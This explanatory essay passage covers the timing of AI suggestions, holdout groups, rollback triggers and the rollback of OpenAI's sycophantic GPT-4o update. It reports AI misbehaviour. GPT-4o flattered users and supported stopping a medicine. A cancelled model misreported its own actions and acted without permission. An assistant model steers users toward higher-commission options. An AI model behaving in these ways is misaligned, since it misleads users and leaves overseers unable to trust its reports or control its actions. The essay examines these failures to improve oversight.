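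In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested offering suggestions at several moments during real work. For five days, 15 professional programmers used an assistant that gave unrequested advice on the quality of their code. They engaged with 52% of the offers made just after they committed changes (recorded a finished piece of work), but dismissed 62% of those made after they declined an edit by the AI.

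The programmers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed offers, compared with 101 seconds for advice they had requested. Kuo and colleagues see the shorter time as a sign that the advice suited what the programmers were thinking about, but the programmers may also have examined the advice less closely. Planting some bad advice among the offers would help to tell the two explanations apart.

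*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found similar differences in a study of 398 unrequested offers of programming help. Users engaged with 53% of them, ignored or missed 35%, and had their work disrupted by 12%. Engagement was highest, at 73%, after a change of several lines. Good timing makes help less annoying, but it doesn't necessarily protect users from influence. A company could show fewer suggestions but influence its users more by choosing moments when they are receptive.

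Delaying suggestions gives people time to form their own ideas, much as having them record an answer first does. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, such as that urine does not relieve a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas first.

The ideas of people who started alone overlapped less with the AI's (a score of 0.65 compared with 0.90). The design explains part of this gap, since those people had written at least three ideas before they saw any of the AI's. The score also rises with the number of AI ideas a person requests. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each AI idea would score 0.6 if there were four AI ideas and 0.9 if there were nine. People who started alone also listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), though this could be chance (p = 0.063), and the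 ideas on each person's list were not significantly more varied. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a delay preserves people's first ideas than that it widens the range of their ideas.

A delay can also last too long. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three students design products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 checking their work. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI. The table compares three of the five groups.

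| Access to AI | Creativity rating | Distinct ideas before selection | Submitted text that existed before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | about 4 | 22% |
| While collecting ideas | 4.88 | about 20 | 71% |
| While selecting ideas | 4.52 | about 4 | 5% |

Giving teams the same 15 minutes of AI access in the second stage instead of the first lowered the rating by 0.62 standard deviations. Teams that got the AI late did not do significantly better than teams without it. Many teams with late access went back to looking for ideas, with little time left to compare the new ones. In the selection stage, 29% of the late-access teams' requests were for new options, compared with 11% for teams that had the AI from the start. The late-access teams also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI.

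The researchers told the AI to generate ideas in the first stage and to refine them in the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. But teams with access throughout had the same refining assistant in the second stage, and their work was about as good as that of teams with early access only.

Early access reduced the number of their own ideas in teams' notes from 3.9 to 1.3, a drop that the ratings do not measure. A company that wants the best product may accept that, but a teacher who wants students to learn to think of ideas probably would not.

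Huang and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with Qin and colleagues' because both of Qin's groups got help before they had to select anything. The two experiments suggest asking people for a few ideas first, then offering help while they are still considering their options. For example, the nurse could note that she wants $80,000, help with moving and a week to decide, then ask the assistant what she has missed. Qin and colleagues used roughly this order but did not rate the ideas' quality, so the order's effect on quality is still uncertain.

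### More AI examples, more variety

In one experiment, seeing more AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Each person first saw some example ideas. In some groups, earlier participants wrote all the examples, while in others ChatGPT wrote a few or many of them. Every new idea then became an example for later participants in the same group.

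Groups that saw many AI examples produced a more varied collection of ideas, and the variety grew faster. Seeing only a few did not have this effect. Individual ideas did not become more creative, even with many AI examples.

This seems to contradict the evidence on narrowing, but the comparison was different. People in the groups without AI still saw other people's ideas, which can also make their own ideas more alike. ChatGPT's examples may have helped by bringing in ideas from outside the group. Participants also only read the examples, rather than working with an assistant. So if a company hides AI suggestions, the effect on variety may depend on what people see instead.

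It also matters whether the AI makes suggestions or asks questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that an AI that asked questions broadened people's ideas. An AI that made suggestions narrowed them in a task about unusual uses for objects, but not in a later study of product ideas. The paper suggests that people who design products have to identify a real need, so they may use a suggestion as inspiration instead of adopting it.

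### Whom a random order protects

An assistant can also vary which option it recommends first. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant's maker earns a different amount from each option and does not know what the user likes. In this model, the maker's best strategy is to offer one option at a time and ask whether the user wants that one or something else. The user accepts an option if it is at least as good as the average of the others.

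Suppose three hotels pay the assistant's maker commissions of $10, $5 and $1. A customer likes the $1 hotel best, values the $5 hotel half as much and has no interest in the $10 hotel. If the assistant always offers the $10 hotel first, she refuses it and then chooses the $1 hotel from the other two, so the maker earns only $1. If the assistant offers the $5 hotel first, she accepts it because it is as good as the average of the other two, and the maker earns $5.

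The maker can't know this in advance, so it does better by randomising. Under the paper's formula, it should offer the $10 hotel first 53% of the time and the $5 hotel first the other 47%, and never start with the $1 hotel. This guarantees the maker an average of at least 58% of the most it could have earned from any customer. But this customer now ends up in her second choice 47% of the time, whereas the fixed order would always have given her her first choice.

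In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio uses the result to argue that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, which he considers relevant to demands for full transparency. In the model, however, "fragile" means that the algorithm may earn its maker little. The paper is purely theoretical, and the users in its model can judge the average value of any set of options without effort, which real users often can't do.

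To protect users, the assistant would have to choose the order without regard to commission, as the coin flips did in the Anthropic trial. If 86% of people follow the agent whichever option it favours, the share who choose a given option is

0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 50%.

Randomising stops the agents from moving the whole group in one direction, but each person's choice still depends heavily on the random result. It is also appropriate only when the options are about equally good, so it should not be used to choose a dose of medicine, for example.

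### Holdout groups

A holdout group limits exposure for its own members and reveals the assistant's effect on everyone else. A company can assign one in three ways:

- *By occasion.* The assistant hides its suggestions on a random 5% of each user's emails. Everyone loses a little help, but earlier suggestions may still influence the emails without any.
- *By user.* A random 5% of new users get no suggestions for several months. This avoids carry-over from their own use of the assistant.
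- *By group.* Whole offices go without, because colleagues read and imitate one another's emails. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly kept their groups separate, so that people without AI examples saw only ideas from others without them.

A company that combines the first two methods can measure carry-over. In the earlier example, users who had never seen a suggestion would choose the option 50% of the time. Regular users would choose it 60% of the time when the assistant hid the suggestion and 86% when it appeared. A company whose only method was to hide suggestions on some occasions would miss the 10 points of carry-over and estimate the effect at 26 points instead of 36.

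The comparison should cover what people chose, how varied their choices were and what they said they believed in a later survey, as well as their speed and errors. It should include everyone randomly assigned to receive suggestions, even those who ignored them, so that the groups stay comparable.

A large company can measure the effect of suggestions with a small holdout group. Suppose 70% of users with suggestions accept a job offer at once, compared with 65% of those without. With 95,000 people in the first group and 5,000 in the second, the standard error of this 5-point difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the company would easily detect it. With 950 and 50 people, the standard error would be about 7 points, too large for the company to detect the difference reliably.

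The holdout group can also supply training data free of the assistant's direct influence. Suppose a company trains its next model on the choices of people who always see suggestions. An option that half of them would have chosen unaided appears in 86% of the records. The new model will predict that option more confidently, so the suggestion will pass a confidence threshold more often. In the holdout group's records, the option still appears 50% of the time. If the group is too small to train a model, the company can still use the group's records to check how well the model predicts unaided choices.

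Mozannar and colleagues' method has a related problem. Their model learns from programmers' responses to suggestions, but programmers can't respond to hidden suggestions, so the model gets no data on which ones it should have shown. To correct such mistakes, a company would have to show a small random share of the suggestions it would normally hide.

Even a holdout group's records may contain some AI influence. Its members may use another company's assistant or pick up phrases from AI-written emails. The company can ask members whether they use other assistants, but it cannot control the emails they receive.

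## What can be undone afterwards?

Limits on exposure only work if they are in place before a suggestion appears. Rollback afterwards depends on what someone has saved by then. The table lists four things that a company or user might restore.

| What to restore | What someone must have saved | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The old model, its hidden instructions and software that can run it | What users have already read, believed and done |
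| Stored profile or memory | A dated copy of the profile | Old chats, and any model already trained on them |
| Document | Earlier drafts, including anything the user wrote before she saw a suggestion | Her memory of the suggestion, and copies that other people hold |
| Action | A log of what the agent did, and the state of things before it acted | Whatever other people have seen or done in response |

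Restoring one of these does not restore the others. If the maker of the nurse's assistant withdrew the model that drafted her letter, the assistant might still have a note that she asks for small raises, and the hospital would still have the letter.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The best-documented rollback of a model is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, it promised better problem-solving, better timing in saving memories and a model that was "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". But the updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero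 cometió más errores* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

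An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the company adds one new signal with a weight of 20%, the honest answer still leads:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06.

If it adds both, the honest answer falls behind:

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.08.

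OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

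The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had just rewarded. Ratings were likely to improve whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Fortune reported that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said all free users had the older version and paying users would hopefully get it later that day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even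 a few days' exposure could affect many people.

A rollback does not remove problems that the restored version already had. Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", but OpenAI went back only one version, so some of the flattery may have remained. GPT-4o stayed in use for months afterwards. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that associated GPT-4o with several cases of serious harm after long conversations and counted at least 13 lawsuits. These associations do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm, and they are not limited to the withdrawn update.

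OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop the launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor.

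### Later reversals

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI intended the update to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say what kind of content triggered them.

Two months later, OpenAI reversed a change for nearly the opposite reason. It had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold. heise online's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* reports that paying users had GPT-4o back within about a week. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Such attachment is weak evidence that the older model was better for people, since its flattery may have helped to create it. But some users had lost help they valued, without warning. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February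 2026.

A company can also correct a model by releasing a new version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to make it briefer and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August, Infobae reports. Its score on a test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders can't tell how well the update reduced it. A rollback to the previous version would have avoided the new errors but also brought back the old tone.

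### A trigger set in advance

In April 2025, OpenAI had no rule for weighing its testers' doubts against good ratings. A *rollback trigger* is such a rule for a model already in use. It specifies a measurement, a threshold, and a person who must act when the measurement crosses the threshold.

Suppose an email assistant drafts replies to job offers. When accepting and asking for time are both reasonable, its maker randomly gives 5,000 users a day a draft that accepts and another 5,000 one that asks for time. The flip rate has been steady at 10 percentage points, and each day's figure has a standard error of about 1 point. The maker decides to restore the old model if the flip rate exceeds 12 points after an update.

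Chance alone would push the figure above 12 on about 2.3% of days. Over 30 days of checks, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%.

Requiring two days in a row above the threshold would cut this to about 1.5%. If the update really had raised the flip rate to 15 points, the trigger would still almost certainly go off on the second day. (These figures assume that each day's errors are independent.)

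A trigger meant to detect when users' letters are becoming less varied could compare them with letters from a holdout group. That way, a hiring season in which most people apply for similar jobs would not set it off.

The baseline should also stay fixed. If the maker compared each monthly update only with the previous one, 12 updates could each add 1 point to the flip rate without setting off the trigger, even though together they would more than double the rate.

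The person in charge needs the authority to restore the old model without the agreement of the team that launched the new one. Otherwise, people who spent months on the update will decide whether a bad figure is reason enough to withdraw it.

No major developer appears to publish a trigger of this kind. OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour, but gave no numerical threshold and did not say who would decide. Its note on o4-mini does not give the number of flags that led to the withdrawal. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation covers only a model's capabilities.

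A trigger also covers only what a company has thought to measure. A limit on the flip rate for job offers would not have detected GPT-4o's sycophancy. A company could test for that better by giving the model both people's accounts of the same quarrel, separately, and counting how often it tells both that they are right.

### Profiles, documents and actions

Resetting a personal profile can be harder than it looks, because a company may keep the same information in several places. ChatGPT can draw on past chats and on *saved memories*, which are details about the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that the two have separate settings. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the information from old chats. If the nurse deleted a memory that she asks for small raises,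 ChatGPT might infer this again from her previous letters.

Some users can restore an earlier set of saved memories by date, according to *Memory FAQ*, an unofficial copy of an OpenAI help page. This is useful if the nurse knows when the assistant's memories about her became inaccurate. But it could also undo later changes she wants to keep, such as her new address.

A reset can't remove what a model has already learned from a user. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may train on chats and saved memories if the user has left the relevant setting on. Users can turn the setting off at any time, but that does not retrain existing models.

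Documents are the easiest to restore, since many word processors keep old versions. However, the nurse's letter began as the assistant's draft, so its earliest version contains the figure $73,000, and her original figure of $80,000 doesn't appear in any version. She could recover it only if she had written it down before asking for help.

Actions are the hardest to undo, and assistants are taking more of them. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working for a user between conversations, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Under the company's rules for its models, agents should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. For example, an agent could move a file to the bin instead of deleting it, or leave an email as a draft.

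A pause before an action is often more useful than a way to undo it afterwards. Once the hospital has read the nurse's letter, a second one asking for $80,000 wouldn't undo the first, because the hospital would already know that she had been willing to ask for $76,000. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which can now predict the user's next message, includes such a pause. Pressing Tab only puts the predicted text in the message box, and the user still has to send it.

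The log of an agent's actions should come from the software that runs the model, because the model's own account may be wrong. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). A user who relied on such a model's summary might not know which actions to reverse.

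### Beliefs and lost practice

When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it changed the advice people would receive from then on, but this did not help anyone who had already acted on the flattering version's advice. OpenAI's account does not mention contacting such users. A company that records which version answered each message could send them a correction. This might not change their beliefs, since debriefings did not reverse the effect of biased completions, but it could prompt someone to see a doctor before stopping a medicine.

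Rollback can't restore lost practice either. If the nurse had let her assistant write every difficult letter for a year, she would still lack that year's practice after switching it off. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of how people might recover their ability to explore alternatives after help stops, but no experiment has tested it yet.

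The theory follows two quantities. *Breadth*, *B*, is the share of possible approaches that a person has explored without help. *Compression*, *C*, is how strongly her thinking concentrates on the assistant's approach. If *A* is 1 while she receives full help and 0 while she works alone, they change at the rates

d*B*/d*t* = *ρ*(1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)

d*C*/d*t* = *αA*(1 − *B*) − *δC*.

Here *ρ* is how fast she finds approaches alone, *α* is how strongly help concentrates her thinking, and *δ* is how fast that concentration fades. Full help stops *B* from growing and increases *C*, with the largest increase when she has explored little. After help stops, *C* falls gradually, halving every (ln 2)/*δ* units of time.

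Battu compares two people who get the same amount of help, one at the start and the other after working alone for a while. If *ρ* is greater than *δ*, early help leaves more compression. In Battu's illustration, *ρ* is 0.35, *δ* is 0.12, and each person spends four units of time with help and four without. The person helped early ends with 35% of the range of thought she would have without compression, and the person helped late ends with 57%. To get back to 80%, the first person needs another 16.8 units of time and the second needs 9.1.

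These numbers illustrate the equations and do not come from data. A unit of time could be a minute or a month. The model can't show that people recover, because it assumes that compression fades. Battu notes that lasting loss could occur if, for example, compression also slowed the growth of breadth. If *δ* is greater than *ρ*, early help leaves less compression than late help.

Battu proposes an experiment in which people work out what causes what in a small artificial system. Some would get help immediately, some after exploring alone, and some not at all. Everyone would then solve related problems unaided while researchers measured how varied their hypotheses were. Battu's theory would fail if the two assisted groups did not differ, or if the difference vanished as soon as help stopped. If the theory held, a company would need to keep comparing users with a holdout group after a rollback,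 because restoring the old model would not immediately return their choices to normal.

### Habits that reach the next model

A withdrawn feature can also affect later models. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and its training accidentally rewarded references to goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread beyond that personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when that training reuses the model's outputs.

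OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but by then it had already begun training GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 never had this personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a model had instead picked up a preference for one measure of farm productivity, its maker might not have noticed.

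Users' choices can carry an old model's influence into a new one as well. Suppose an assistant raises an option's share from 50% to 86%, as in the earlier example of a holdout group, and the maker withdraws the assistant after two months. In a full year of records, the option would appear

(10 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.86) / 12 = 56%

of the time. The maker could leave out the affected choices if it had recorded which model version and which suggestion each user saw. But this would not remove choices that people made later, without a suggestion, out of habits they had formed during those two months.
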